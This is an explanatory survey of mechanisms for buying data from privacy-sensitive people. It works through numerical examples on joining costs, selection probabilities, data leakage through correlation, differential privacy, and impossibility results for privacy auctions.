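The joining cost J is the amount the analyst budgets for each agent who joins, although only those who sell receive the money. It equals the extra privacy loss of the agent at the threshold minus the benefit of using the platform. J doesn't depend on the selection probabilities, so the analyst has to set it aside before buying any data.

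With h = 0.4c, g = 0.2c and w = 0.1, the joining cost per person in the population is θ × (0.2ĉ − 0.1). At a threshold of ĉ = 1.8, this is 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.208, which leaves the analyst 0.292 for data out of a budget of 0.5 per person. At full participation, the joining cost rises to 0.30 and leaves 0.20 for data.

Liao and colleagues write that an analyst with a fairly small budget can still get an unbiased estimate by lowering the chance of selection. This is true only if the budget exceeds J, a condition that appears in their proof. In the example, no menu can get everybody to join on a budget of 0.25 per person, however rarely the analyst buys. The highest possible joining rate is just under 90%, and the joining cost would then use up the whole budget.

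### Why total payments can fall as more people join

In the running example, at a given chance of selection, total payments rise with the number of joiners because the threshold agent has a higher cost and the benefit w stays at 0.1. Liao and colleagues show that total payments need not rise when the platform becomes more useful, or leaks more about people who stay away, as participation grows. Each joiner then needs less money, and the saving can outweigh the expense of paying more joiners.

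Suppose w = 0.6θ and the analyst selects one joiner in five. At a participation rate of 50%, the payment is 0.90 and spending is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.09 per person. At full participation, the payment is 0.20 and spending falls to 0.04. Such a low payment works only if joiners can't refuse to sell. Even then, if 1% of joiners left, more would follow.

### The best selection rule for a given rate

For any given participation rate, Liao and colleagues find the selection probabilities that minimise the worst-case weighted sum within the budget. They assume that virtual cost never falls as cost rises. The rule for joiners is

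A(c) = χ if v(c) is at most v̂, and η/√v(c) if it is higher

The constants χ, η and v̂ depend on the budget, the population size, the weight γ and the costs. Under the rule, the chance of selection either stays constant across low virtual costs and then falls as virtual cost rises, or falls throughout. For costs above the threshold, the menu can list any probability no higher than the joiners' and small enough to attract nobody.

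When the budget is low, the rule falls throughout and has an explicit formula:

A(c) = (B̄ − J)/(√v(c) × K)

K is the average of √v over the population, counting non-joiners as 0. This is the inverse-square-root rule applied to the budget left after the joining cost.

In the example with full participation, the formula gives agents with a cost of 1 a 23.8% chance of selection, falling to 13.8% for agents with a cost of 2. Payments run from 2.30 to 3.38, which is more than anyone's cost because selection is rare. The worst-case variance is 4.87/n, compared with 5/n if every joiner has the same chance of selection, so varying the chance with cost matters little here.

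### What counts as a low budget

The adversary who picks the worst data faces a new consideration when some people stay away. Changing a few joiners' answers from no to yes still changes the variance, but it also makes the joiners more like the missing people and so reduces the bias. A yes from joiners with cost c is worse for the analyst only if

1/A(c) > 2m + k, where k = θ × (1 − θ) × n × (1 − γ)/γ

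If everyone joins, k is zero and the condition is the one Chen and colleagues' adversary uses. Otherwise, k grows in proportion to the population.

The low-budget formula is right when the worst case is a population in which all joiners answer yes. This requires that the formula give nobody a selection probability above 1/(2 + k). With a participation rate of 80% and equal weights on variance and bias (γ = 1/2), k is 0.16n, so for 1,000 people the limit is 1/162, or 0.6%. A budget therefore counts as low only if it barely exceeds the joining cost. In the example, the formula would select the cheapest agents 46% of the time, far above the limit.

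In the example with 80% participation and equal weights, the flat part of the rule applies to every joiner once the population reaches 10 people, so all joiners have the same chance of selection. With 19 or more people, the worst case is that every joiner answers no. The variance is then zero and the weighted sum is (1 − γ) × (1 − θ) whatever the selection probabilities are. Many rules are equally good by this measure, and Liao and colleagues present the flat one for simplicity. At these sizes, the analyst can't use their objective to decide how to spend the money left after the joining cost.

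### Eighty per cent or everyone

Flat menus make it easy to compare two participation rates under the same budget of 0.5 per person. The payment P is 0.6ĉ + (0.2ĉ − 0.1)/A, and spending per person is θ × A × P.

| | 80% join | Everyone joins |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.8 | 2 |
| Joining cost per person in the population | 0.208 | 0.300 |
| Money left for data | 0.292 | 0.200 |
| Cost of selecting every joiner, on top of the joining cost | 0.864 | 1.200 |
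| Chance of selection | 0.338 | 1/6 |
| Payment | 1.85 | 3.00 |
| Share of the population whose data the analyst buys | 27% | 17% |
| Worst-case variance | 2.45/n | 5/n |
| Worst-case bias | 0.2 | 0 |

Raising the joining threshold to bring in the last fifth of the population halves everyone's chance of selection. The joining cost takes a larger share of the budget, and the higher threshold raises the payment to everyone, so each unit of selection probability costs more.

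We compare the two menus by their worst-case expected squared error. When everyone joins, it is 5/n. When 80% join and the data rises with cost, it is the larger of 2.45/n (all joiners answer yes) and 0.2² = 0.04 (all joiners answer no).

With 1,000 people, the worst-case squared error is 0.005 if everyone joins and 0.04 if 80% join. With 20 people, it is 0.25 and 0.12. The two menus are equally good at about 125 people, where 5/n = 0.04. Paying for everyone to join gives a lower error above that size, but in a smaller population it is better to accept the missing people and buy more data.

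If we don't assume that data rises with cost, all the joiners might answer yes and all the non-joiners no. The worst case with 80% joining is then 2.45/n + 0.04, and the switch comes at about 64 people.

### Rates between the two

Liao and colleagues state the problem as a choice of both the participation rate and the selection rule, but they take the rate as given because, they argue, a platform is unlikely to sacrifice participation for a single estimate. This also lets their rule apply to both a small start-up and a platform that most people use.

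For flat menus in the running example, raising the rate increases the worst-case variance and reduces the worst-case bias. The best rate, which minimizes the larger of these two errors, is therefore the one at which they are equal.

| People in the population | Error if everyone joins | Error if 80% join | Best rate | Error at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 71% | 0.085 |
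| 125 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 85% | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.040 | 94% | 0.0040 |
| 10,000 | 0.00050 | 0.040 | 98% | 0.00046 |

With 125 people, participation rates of 80% and 100% give the same error, and a rate of 85% cuts that error by more than 40%. With 1,000 people, the best menu leaves out about 63.

Much of this gain depends on the assumption about cost and data. Without it, the analyst has to add the two errors instead of taking the larger. With 1,000 people, the best menu would then leave out only about 9, and the error would be less than 2% lower than with full participation. This is closer to the result when the analyst chooses a cut-off, where the number of people worth leaving out hardly changed with population size.

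### A safer guess about the missing people

Dividing by the number of joiners also affects the comparison. Dominitz and Manski show that if a share m of respondents say yes, the average among respondents can be wrong by as much as (1 − θ) times the larger of m and 1 − m. They recommend counting each missing person as half a yes, which keeps the bias to at most (1 − θ)/2 however the people who stay away would have answered. This limit is smaller unless respondents are evenly split.

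An analyst can use this estimate with a menu, because the number of joiners is known. If the analyst also subtracts 1/2 from each answer before weighting it, the worst-case squared error is 1.5/n with full participation and 0.59/n + 0.01 with 80% participation. For 1,000 people, these errors are 0.0015 and 0.0106. For 20 people, they are 0.075 and 0.040. Full participation gives the smaller error when there are more than about 91 people.

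These errors are lower than the earlier ones for both menus and both population sizes, even though the analyst no longer assumes anything about how data relate to cost. An analyst with a fixed budget can therefore gain more by changing the formula for the estimate than by adjusting the selection probabilities.

### Absolute bias and squared bias

The comparisons so far use squared bias, but Liao and colleagues use absolute bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bias of 0.2 counts as 0.2 in their objective and as 0.04 in the squared error. With equal weights, full participation therefore becomes better than 80% participation once there are about 25 people, instead of 125.

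The absolute version also depends on the units of measurement. If the analyst records answers in percentage points, from 0 to 100, the bias becomes 100 times larger and the variance 10,000 times larger. With the same equal weights, the switch then comes at 2,500 people, although neither the menus nor the people have changed. An analyst who uses this objective therefore has to choose γ to suit the scale of the data. The squared error avoids the problem because variance and squared bias change by the same factor.

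### Two sets of conditions for full participation

Although they do not solve for the best rate, Liao and colleagues give two sets of conditions under which it is 100%. Both sets require the budget to count as low at every participation rate the analyst considers, so that the formula for a rule that falls throughout always applies. Each set then adds one condition:

- In the first set, the benefit of the platform, w(θ), grows fast enough as more people join.
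- In the second, the extra privacy loss from joining, h(ĉ) − g(ĉ), grows slowly enough as more people join.

Either condition limits how much the joining cost rises, so the analyst can afford more joiners without cutting the chance of selection too far. Both conditions come from the same inequality, one by solving for the growth in the benefit and the other by solving for the growth in the privacy loss. They are sufficient conditions, so full participation may also be best when neither holds.

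When the budget counts as low, the worst case is that everyone answers yes, including those who stay away. There is then no bias at any participation rate, and only the variance remains in the objective. The conditions for full participation to be optimal therefore describe when bringing in everyone gives the lowest variance.

The conditions for a low budget are hard to meet in a large population. With 1,000 people, equal weights and a participation rate of 50%, k is 250, so the budget counts as low only if everyone's selection probability is at most 0.4%. The conditions are more relevant to small populations, or to analysts who put nearly all the weight on variance.

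In the running example, variance is lowest at 80% participation, and full participation is better in large populations only because of the bias. For full participation to give the lowest variance, the benefit would have to grow by about 0.006 per percentage point of participation near 100%, but in the example it doesn't grow.

Slower growth in the platform's value still helps. Suppose the platform is worth 0.10 to each user when 80% join and 0.15 when everyone does. The joining cost for full participation falls from 0.30 to 0.25, so the analyst can select 21% of people instead of 17% and pay 2.40 instead of 3.00. Full participation then has the lower squared error of the two menus starting at 95 people instead of 125.

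### What a larger budget buys

Liao and colleagues show that a larger budget always improves the best attainable trade-off. The analyst can still afford every menu it could afford before, and can use the extra money to raise the chance of selection, the participation rate or both.

Because the joining cost comes out of the budget first, a small change in the budget can have a large effect on the amount of data. In the example with full participation, raising the budget by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.6 per person, raises the chance of selection by 50%, from 1/6 to 1/4. Cutting the budget by 20%, from 0.5 to 0.4, halves the chance to 1/12.

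| Budget per person | Chance of selection, 80% join | Chance of selection, everyone joins | Population above which full participation is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.083 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 0.338 | 0.167 | 125 |
| 0.6 | 0.454 | 0.250 | 75 |

Extra money spent on raising selection probabilities does not reduce the error if too few people join. With 1,000 people and participation fixed at 80%, the worst-case squared error is 0.04 at all three budgets, because all of it is bias. If everyone joins, the error falls from 0.011 at the lowest budget to 0.003 at the highest.

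## How do other people's decisions change whether a person joins?

Whether a person joins may depend on what others do as well as on the payment. If other people's data already reveal a lot about someone, staying out protects their privacy less, so a smaller payment is enough to persuade them to join. If the analyst offers something that improves as more people contribute, some people will join only if many others do.

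### When other people's data reveal a lot

Liao and colleagues divide the population into groups and give each group two measures, one of how correlated its members' data are with each other's and one of how correlated they are with everyone else's. Patients with the same disease, for example, may have similar readings, so data from some of them reveal something about the rest. Stronger correlation raises both privacy losses in the earlier model, the loss g(c) from staying away and the loss h(c) from joining.

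In the running example, h was 0.4c and g was 0.2c, and the analyst had to pay 1.60 for a 50% chance of selection to get 80% of people to join. Suppose a stronger correlation raises both losses by 0.2c, to 0.6c and 0.4c. Joining still adds 0.2c to a person's privacy loss. But selling now adds only 0.4c to a joiner's loss, instead of 0.6c, because the analyst already knows more about them. The payment that keeps the threshold at 1.8 falls to

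0.4 × 1.8 + (0.36 − 0.1)/0.5 = 1.24

If the analyst kept paying 1.60, everyone would join.

Liao and colleagues prove that the payment falls as correlation rises, provided that h(ĉ) − g(ĉ), the extra privacy loss from joining at the threshold, doesn't rise. The condition matters because the payment also has to cover this loss. If the stronger correlation raised h to 0.6c and left g at 0.2c, the payment would rise to 1.96. This could happen if other people's data helped the analyst interpret a member's activity but revealed nothing about outsiders.

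The condition is stricter than necessary. With a flat menu, the payment falls as long as the rise in h − g is smaller than the chance of selection times the rise in h. If that chance is 50%, the payment falls when staying away would avoid less than half of the additional loss.

Liao and colleagues find that participation can rise or fall when payments drop, because an analyst with a fixed budget also chooses how to spend the savings. In the example, with a budget of 0.5 per person, the analyst could get 80% of people to join and select 34% of them. After the rise in correlation, the same budget brings in 92% of people if the analyst keeps the chance of selection at 34%, but only 75% if the analyst raises it to 60%.

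The analyst may also pay different groups different amounts for the same data. If both groups have a 50% chance of selection and a threshold of 1.8, members of a weakly correlated group would receive 1.60 and members of a strongly correlated group would receive 1.24.

### Two people and one buyer

Liao and colleagues take the privacy losses as given. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) derives them from the correlations between people's data. Its analyst is a platform that wants to predict something about each person, perhaps to target advertising, and not just to estimate an average.

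Two people each have a trait with variance 1, and the correlation between the traits is ρ. Each person can sell a reading of their own trait that contains random error, also with variance 1. The platform's information about a person is how much the data reduce the squared error of its prediction of their trait. Each unit of information is worth 1 to the platform and causes the person a privacy loss of v, whichever person's data it comes from.

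A person's own reading alone provides 0.5 units. The other person's reading alone provides ρ²/2. If the other person has already sold, a person's own reading adds only

(2 − ρ²)² / (2 × (4 − ρ²))

The platform has to pay only v times this amount, because the person has already lost the rest of their privacy. The table shows the result for v = 2.

| Correlation | Information from the other person's data | Information added by own data | Lowest payment a person accepts if the other sells |
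|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.408 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.222 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.33 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the platform wouldn't buy from one person alone, because the data would cost 1.00 and bring in 0.905, counting what they reveal about both people. But it can buy from both for 0.44 each. This gives it 0.627 units of information about each person, worth 1.25 in total, and a profit of 0.37. Each person loses 1.25 in privacy and receives 0.44, so they end up 0.81 worse off. Neither would gain by refusing, because the other's data would reveal enough to leave them 0.81 worse off anyway. The two people and the platform together are 1.25 worse off than if nobody had sold.

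Buying from both people also costs less in total than buying from one (0.89 compared with 1.00). Acemoglu and colleagues show that this happens whenever the correlation is above about 0.85.

Whether the sale does harm overall depends on v. If v is below 1, the information is worth more to the platform than the privacy is to the two people, so correlation only lowers their payments. If v is above 2.8, the platform can't buy profitably at a correlation of 0.9. If v is between 1 and 2.8, people share their data even though everyone's combined losses exceed the combined gains.

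The harm can be greater when people value privacy differently. Suppose v is 0.5 for one person and 5 for the other. The first sells for 0.25. The second refuses to sell and receives nothing, but still loses 5 × 0.405 = 2.03 in privacy, more than twice the platform's gain of 0.905.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market outcome is efficient if nobody who values their privacy at more than 1 per unit has data correlated with anyone else's. If any such person's data is correlated with someone else's, there are always some privacy valuations for which the outcome is inefficient. When these people's losses are large enough, closing the market would increase the combined welfare of people and platforms. In an example with two communities of ten people, fairly small correlations between the communities are enough to make closing the market better.

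Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. A tax set separately for each person would solve it, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider this impractical. They propose that a third party transform each person's data before the platform receives it, to remove its correlation with other people's data.

### Objections to the argument

Many economists argue that markets produce too little data sharing, because data improve services and innovation, which benefits people other than the seller. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues allows for a version of this. When v is below 1, information about other people benefits society, and the platform is right to collect it. So the disagreement is partly about how many people value their privacy more than platforms value the information, and how closely those people resemble others who are happy to sell.

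The result also depends on whether people value privacy differently. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if everyone values privacy equally, the outcome is efficient when that value is low or sufficiently high. They describe the model of Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) as largely complementary to their own. In that model, symmetric users sell their data to a single platform, and firms use the data to set personalised prices.

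A further objection is that each person's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. In the example with v = 2, both people selling for 0.44 is an equilibrium, but so is both refusing, since a lone seller would be paid 0.44 for a privacy loss of 1.00. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can bring about the equilibrium it prefers. Without that assumption, the platform would have to offer one person 1.00 and the other 0.44 to be sure that both sell. The first person would then sell whatever the other did, and the second would sell knowing this. These offers would cost 1.44 and bring in 1.25, so the platform would buy nothing, and both people would keep their privacy.

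If v were 1.5, the corresponding offers would be 0.75 and 0.33, the platform would profit by 0.17, and the two people would lose 0.80 in total. So some of the oversharing remains even when people can't be led to expect the worst of each other.

### The privacy paradox

People say they value privacy but give away their data for little or nothing, which is known as the privacy paradox. One explanation is that they don't value privacy much, and that their behaviour is better evidence of this than their words.

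Leakage may also explain a low payment, because the person may have little privacy left to sell. In the example with v = 2, people accept 0.44 and the platform gains 0.627 units of information about each of them. An observer who divided the payment by the information gained would infer that people value their privacy at 0.71 per unit. That is less than the platform's value of 1, so the observer would conclude that the sale was efficient, although people's true value is 2.

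How much of the paradox this explains depends on how well other people's data predict someone's own. A correlation of 0.5 with one other person lowers the payment by only 18%. But if the person and 20 others all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the payment falls by 59% under the price formula of Acemoglu and colleagues. Leakage therefore explains the paradox better for information such as tastes and habits, which many people's data help to predict, than for facts found only in the person's own records.

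Other explanations don't involve leakage. Liao and colleagues cite research in which people choose services mainly for their popularity, convenience and price, even when their data might be misused. People may also not know what a company collects. These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions. If leakage is the main reason, the same person should ask for more money when few others have shared their data. If people don't value privacy, the number of others who have shared should make no difference. Both papers on leakage are theoretical, so they don't test this.

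### When the estimate is the reward

People may also join because they want the analyst's results. Patients with a rare disease might give their records to a study in the hope of better treatment. In *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents*, Cummings, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) study an analyst who offers the estimate itself, rather than money, as the reward for joining.

The analyst uses the data of everyone who joins and gives each person a weight w in the average, with the weights adding up to 1. The analyst then adds random noise with a variance of 2/η² to provide differential privacy. If the data lie between 0 and 1, a person with weight w has a privacy loss of ε = w × η. The analyst can therefore protect people with high privacy costs by giving them smaller weights, whereas earlier mechanisms gave them a smaller chance of selection.

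Cummings and colleagues assume that the analyst knows everyone's cost and that each data point comes from the same distribution whatever the person's cost. Any weights that add up to 1 then give an unbiased estimate, with

variance = σ² × (sum of w²) + 2/η²

where σ² is the variance of the data. Without privacy costs, equal weights would be best. But a person with cost c joins only if the benefit of the estimate, minus c × w × η, is at least as large as the benefit of staying away. Under equal weights, people with high costs might refuse.

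For any given η, the best plan gives equal weight to the people with the lowest costs and gives everyone else a weight inversely proportional to their cost. The mechanism of Chen and colleagues pools selection probabilities in a similar way, but here the weights fall in proportion to 1/c, not 1/√v. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the analyst keeps weights equal wherever possible and lowers them only when someone would otherwise leave.

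In a simpler version of the model, each person has a limit on their privacy loss and joins if the plan stays within it. Suppose 100 people would be split equally between yes and no. Ninety accept a loss of at most 0.1, and ten accept up to 2.

| Plan | η | Weight of each of the 90 | Weight of each of the 10 | Privacy loss of each of the 10 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.0225 |
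| Everyone at their limit | 29 | 0.003 | 0.069 | 2.00 | 0.0145 |
| Best plan | 18.9 | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.99 | 0.0131 |

Under the best plan, the ten more relaxed people lose only half as much privacy as they would accept. Using their full limits would reduce the noise but make the estimate depend too heavily on ten answers. These ten people would have the same weight if some had a limit of 1 and others a limit of 5.

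In both versions, the best plan gives everybody a positive weight, so everyone joins. Cummings and colleagues explain this as a self-reinforcing effect. More members make the estimate more accurate, and they also reduce each member's privacy loss because the result depends less on any one person. With equal weights and η = 10, each member's privacy loss would be 0.2 in a group of 50 and 0.1 in a group of 100. Someone who accepts a loss of at most 0.1 would join only the larger group.

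In the model of Liao and colleagues, by contrast, privacy losses grow as more people join. The two papers count different harms. Differential privacy limits what the use of a person's own data can reveal, but not what the analyst learns about that person from other people's data. Even so, in both models other people's participation can make a person more willing to join, either by reducing what they lose by joining or by increasing what they lose by staying away.

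People who weigh accuracy against privacy also have to predict how accurate the estimate will be, which depends on who else joins. Multiple equilibria can therefore arise again, because someone who expects few others to join may stay out. In the version with limits, people need to know only their own weight and η.

That version also gives nobody a reason to lie about their limit. Claiming a stricter limit can only make the estimate worse, and claiming a looser one risks a privacy loss the person won't accept. This reasoning relies on people not caring about privacy losses within their limit. If they do care, someone could exaggerate their cost to get a smaller weight and still receive nearly the same estimate.

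### Paying people who also want the estimate

Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, deal with this by adding payments to a model in which only the agents know their costs. As before, they can lie about their costs but not about their data. People who stay away don't see the estimate and have only their own data to rely on, which gives an expected squared error of σ². The truthful payment, averaged over the other agents' costs, is

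payment = c × ε(c) + ∫ ε(z) dz − (σ² − error), with the integral running from c upwards

The first two terms are the earlier payment formula with the privacy loss ε replacing the selection probability. The last term is the estimate's value to the agent, which the analyst can subtract from the payment.

The analyst wants to minimise the error plus total payments. A more accurate estimate helps the analyst directly and also allows lower payments to each of the n agents, so accuracy counts n + 1 times. Apart from a constant, the analyst minimises

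(n + 1) × error + (sum of ε × virtual cost)

The solution gives each agent whose virtual cost is below a cut-off a weight proportional to the distance between that cost and the cut-off. The analyst doesn't use data from agents above it. The plan of Cummings and colleagues gives everyone a positive weight, because anyone will join without payment if their weight is small enough. In this solution, the analyst pays for each unit of privacy loss, and data from agents above the cut-off aren't worth the price.

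For example, suppose 1,000 people have costs spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are split equally between yes and no. The best plan uses data only from the 18% of people with costs below about 1.18. The people with the lowest costs have a privacy loss of 0.17. They earn 0.18 for their data, but access to the estimate is worth 0.24 to them, so under the formula they would pay the analyst about 0.06. Everyone else would pay more, although the mechanism's definition allows only payments to participants of zero or more. Fallah and colleagues also consider the case where people who stay away can use the estimate too. Payments are then higher, but the best privacy losses are the same.

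Ignoring 82% of people causes no bias here because Fallah and colleagues assume that cost and data are unrelated. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for financial data, for example, and that the sample would then need correcting.

### Who adds the noise

Under central differential privacy, which the plans so far use, agents hand over their raw data and trust the analyst to add noise. Under local differential privacy, agents add noise to their own data before sharing it, an approach some of Apple's systems use. Agents don't have to trust the analyst, but the estimate is much less accurate.

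Suppose 1,000 people each accept a privacy loss of 0.1 and are again split equally between yes and no. If the analyst adds the noise, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.02. If each person adds it, the noise in a single answer has a variance of 200, and the average of the answers has a standard deviation of about 0.45, which makes it of little use for estimating a share between 0 and 1.

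Fallah and colleagues prove that, for any weighted average of locally protected data, there is a centrally protected weighted average with the same privacy losses and no larger error, so the analyst never does worse with central protection.

The best local plan may still give some people more privacy than the best central plan. If one person's virtual cost is slightly above the others', the best local plan can leave out that person's data while the best central plan uses it. Under central privacy, leaving out one person's data gives everyone else's more weight, which raises their privacy losses and payments. Under local privacy, each person's loss depends only on the noise they add, so the analyst can give the others more weight without paying them more.

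## What if a stated cost, or a refusal, already reveals the data?

So far, agents could state a cost, pick an offer or turn one down without revealing anything sensitive. This stops being true when cost and data are linked. In the earlier survey of 3,000 people with two offers, suppose everyone who sells at 1.80 has x = 0 and everyone who sells at 2 has x = 1. The analyst can then work out the answers of the other 2,200 people, who sold nothing and were not paid.

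People who expect this have a reason to choose differently. An agent with a cost of 1.8 could pretend to have a low cost or stay away, but staying away also reveals something if only people with high costs do it. Ghosh and Roth give the example of a woman who visits a cancer specialist and then puts a much higher price on her privacy. Pai and Roth add that in a survey on AIDS the stated costs might fall into two clusters. The analyst could then learn something about how common the illness is before buying any data.

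### An auction for privacy

Ghosh and Roth first set this problem aside and assume that agents mind only about the use of their data. An agent loses v × ε, where v is the agent's valuation of privacy and ε measures how much the published result depends on that agent. An analyst with a total budget B then runs this auction for the data of n people:

1. Everyone states a valuation, and the analyst sorts the valuations from lowest to highest.
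2. The analyst finds the largest number k for which the kth valuation divided by n − k is at most B/k.
3. The analyst adds up the answers of the k people with the lowest valuations and counts everyone else as half a yes.
4. The analyst adds random noise with an average size of n − k and publishes the total.
5. Each of the k people receives B/k, or the next person's valuation divided by n − k if that is smaller.

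One answer changes the total by at most 1, so noise with an average size of n − k gives each of the k people whose answers are used an ε of 1/(n − k). Suppose 1,000 people have valuations of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and the budget is $8,100. The analyst uses the answers of 900 people, each with an ε of 0.01, and pays each of them $9. Leaving out the other 100 people can make the total wrong by at most 50, and the noise has an average size of 100.

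An error of this size is large for 1,000 people, but $8,100 would also buy the same percentage error for a million people whose valuations are spread over the same range. Each person's answer would then matter only a thousandth as much, so the analyst could pay 900,000 people 0.9 cents each.

The analyst can't save money by using a small random sample, because in this model everyone who might be in the sample loses some privacy. In the earlier sections, only the people selected bore the cost of selling. Ghosh and Roth prove that an estimate within 25 of the true total for 1,000 people requires buying an ε of at least 0.01 from at least 900 of them.

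The auction pays nothing to the 100 people with the highest valuations, although their statements helped determine the price and the noise. If people with an illness have high valuations, the auction uses sensitive information about them for free.

### Why no finite payment is enough

Ghosh and Roth then require the analyst to protect the stated valuations as well as the data, and to pay for any loss from the use of either. They prove in three steps that no mechanism that asks for valuations can do this and produce a useful estimate.

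1. **An accurate estimate uses up some privacy.** Suppose the estimate must be on the correct side of one half at least two times in three. The chance that it is above one half is then at least 2/3 if everyone would answer yes and at most 1/3 if everyone would answer no. Changing one person's answer multiplies this chance by at most e^ε, so the values of ε for all n people must add up to at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Ghosh and Roth's own version of this step gives 0.29.
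2. **Payments must cover the loss.** If everyone's valuation is at least $1,000, total payments must be at least $690. If everyone's valuation is at least $1 million, they must be at least $690,000.
3. **The total payment must not give away the valuations.** The analyst sees the total, so differential privacy applies to it too. Any total that is possible with one set of valuations must then be possible with every other set, because differential privacy limits how far a probability can shrink and never lets it reach zero. A total below $690,000 is impossible if everyone's valuation is $1 million, so it is also impossible if everyone's valuation is $1.

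Valuations have no upper limit in this model, so the same reasoning rules out every finite payment. The third step depends on valuations being secret and unlimited. In the auction, the analyst could pay less when valuations were low, because the total payment was allowed to reveal them.

If nobody's valuation could exceed $1,000, the proof would show only that the total must be at least $690. But Ghosh and Roth point out that an analyst who imposes such a limit brings back the original bias, because people with higher valuations would not take part.

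### Hiding the payments does not help

Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, found two gaps in this result. The third step can fail under a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which allows rare exceptions, because a total can then have a tiny probability in one case and zero in another. The proof also assumes that outsiders see the total payment. If they saw only the estimate, the analyst could ask for each person's valuation, pay exactly v × ε and publish a noisy total of the data. The payments would cover everyone's loss, but everyone would overstate their valuation.

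Nissim and colleagues therefore add an honesty condition that applies only to people who don't care about privacy at all. Their proof starts with a population in which everyone has a valuation of 0 and would answer no. Let P be the most anyone can receive when all valuations are 0.

Now suppose one person's answer changes to yes and their valuation becomes enormous. They can't receive more than P, because otherwise someone with the same answer and a valuation of 0 would claim the enormous valuation. At that valuation, P is far too little to make up for any noticeable loss of privacy, so the person's data must have almost no effect on the estimate.

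Next, return the person's valuation to 0, leave their answer at yes and do the same with the next person. After 2n changes, everyone answers yes. Each change moves the probability of any result by less than 1/(6n), so together they move it by less than 1/3. An accurate estimate would require a larger change. The mechanism therefore can't distinguish a population of all yeses from one of all noes, even though nobody in either population cares about privacy.

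The result depends on people objecting to very small effects. Suppose the analyst surveys a random 100 people out of a million and publishes the average. Each person has a one-in-10,000 chance of affecting that average. If nobody loses more than $1 from such a small chance, however much they value their privacy, the analyst can pay everyone $1 and get an accurate estimate.

### When the analyst knows the link

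Fleischer and Lyu avoid the impossibility by never asking for valuations. In *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012), they assume that the analyst knows how valuations are distributed among people with each answer. One of their examples is a database of damaged cars, whose owners would get a lower price if the records were public.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 cars are damaged. Valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100 among owners of undamaged cars and from 0 to 400 among owners of damaged ones. With an ε of 0.1, the analyst offers everyone the same contract, paying $5 if the car turns out to be undamaged and $20 if damaged. Half of each group accepts. The table compares this with an offer of $5 to everyone.

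| | $5 for everyone | $5 or $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of undamaged cars who accept | 400 of 800 | 400 of 800 |
| Owners of damaged cars who accept | 25 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of damaged cars among those who accept | 6% | 20% |
| Share of damaged cars among those who refuse | 30% | 20% |

Under the flat offer, a refusal raises the chance that a car is damaged from 20% to 30%. Under the contract, everyone accepts with probability 1/2, so a refusal reveals nothing about the car and the analyst doesn't need to compensate people who refuse. Because the analyst knows this probability, they can also correct for refusals by doubling the number of damaged cars found. With noise added for privacy, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 32 cars around the true 200, and the analyst spends about $4,000.

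Earlier, it made no difference whether agents stated a cost or chose an offer, but here it does. If the analyst asked for valuations and then applied the same contract, the payments and the estimate would be the same. However, anyone who stated a valuation above 100 would reveal that their car was damaged, even if they sold nothing.

The analyst needs to know how valuations relate to the data, which Roth and Schoenebeck chose not to assume. If the valuations of damaged-car owners actually ran up to 800, only a quarter of them would accept. The analyst would then estimate 100 damaged cars instead of 200, and a refusal would again reveal something about the owner's car.

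The payments could also reveal the data, because anyone who saw an owner receive $20 would know the car was damaged. Fleischer and Lyu add random noise to each payment to prevent this. By their formula, the noise in this example would average $150 in either direction, so nearly half of the people who accepted would owe the analyst money. To pay without this noise, the analyst would have to keep individual payments secret.

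### Offers that people can refuse but not avoid

In *Take it or Leave it*, Ligett and Roth (2012) assume nothing about the link between valuations and data. Their surveyor stands on a street corner and offers random passers-by a fixed price for their data. People can refuse, but they can't avoid the question, and the surveyor uses their refusal.

Ligett and Roth also model privacy loss differently. If the loss depended only on the ε promised for the whole survey, it would be the same whether a person accepted or refused, so people would accept an offer of a single cent. Ligett and Roth instead divide the loss into one part for the decision and another for the data, and people who refuse bear only the first.

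Suppose the surveyor wants an error of at most 10 percentage points and therefore sets ε to 0.1 for each part. One person in ten has an illness. Ill people have a valuation of $20 and healthy people $5, so the decision to accept or refuse an offer can reveal as much as the data itself. The first offer is $1.15.

| | Accepts $1.15 | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 1.15 − 5 × 0.2 = +$0.15 | −5 × 0.1 = −$0.50 |
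| Ill person | 1.15 − 20 × 0.2 = −$2.85 | −20 × 0.1 = −$2.00 |

Healthy people accept and ill people refuse, so a surveyor who knew the valuations could tell that everyone who refused was ill. The $2 loss in the model covers only what outsiders could learn from the number of people approached, the prices offered and a noisy count of those who accepted in the last round.

If too few people accept, the surveyor approaches a new, larger group with a higher price. In this example, the price rises by 15% each time. The surveyor stops when at least 98.75% accept, a figure that follows from the 10-point target.

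| Round | Price | People approached | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.15 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 2 | $1.32 | 16,931 | 90% |
| 3 | $1.52 | 20,986 | 90% |
| 4 | $1.75 | 23,863 | 90% |
| 5 | $2.01 | 26,094 | 100% |

At $2.01, an ill person loses $1.99 by accepting and $2 by refusing, so they accept. The surveyor bases the estimate on the last round only and finds that about 10% of people are ill. Using the people who accepted in the first round would have given an estimate of zero. Because each round approaches new people, nobody can gain by refusing and waiting for a better offer.

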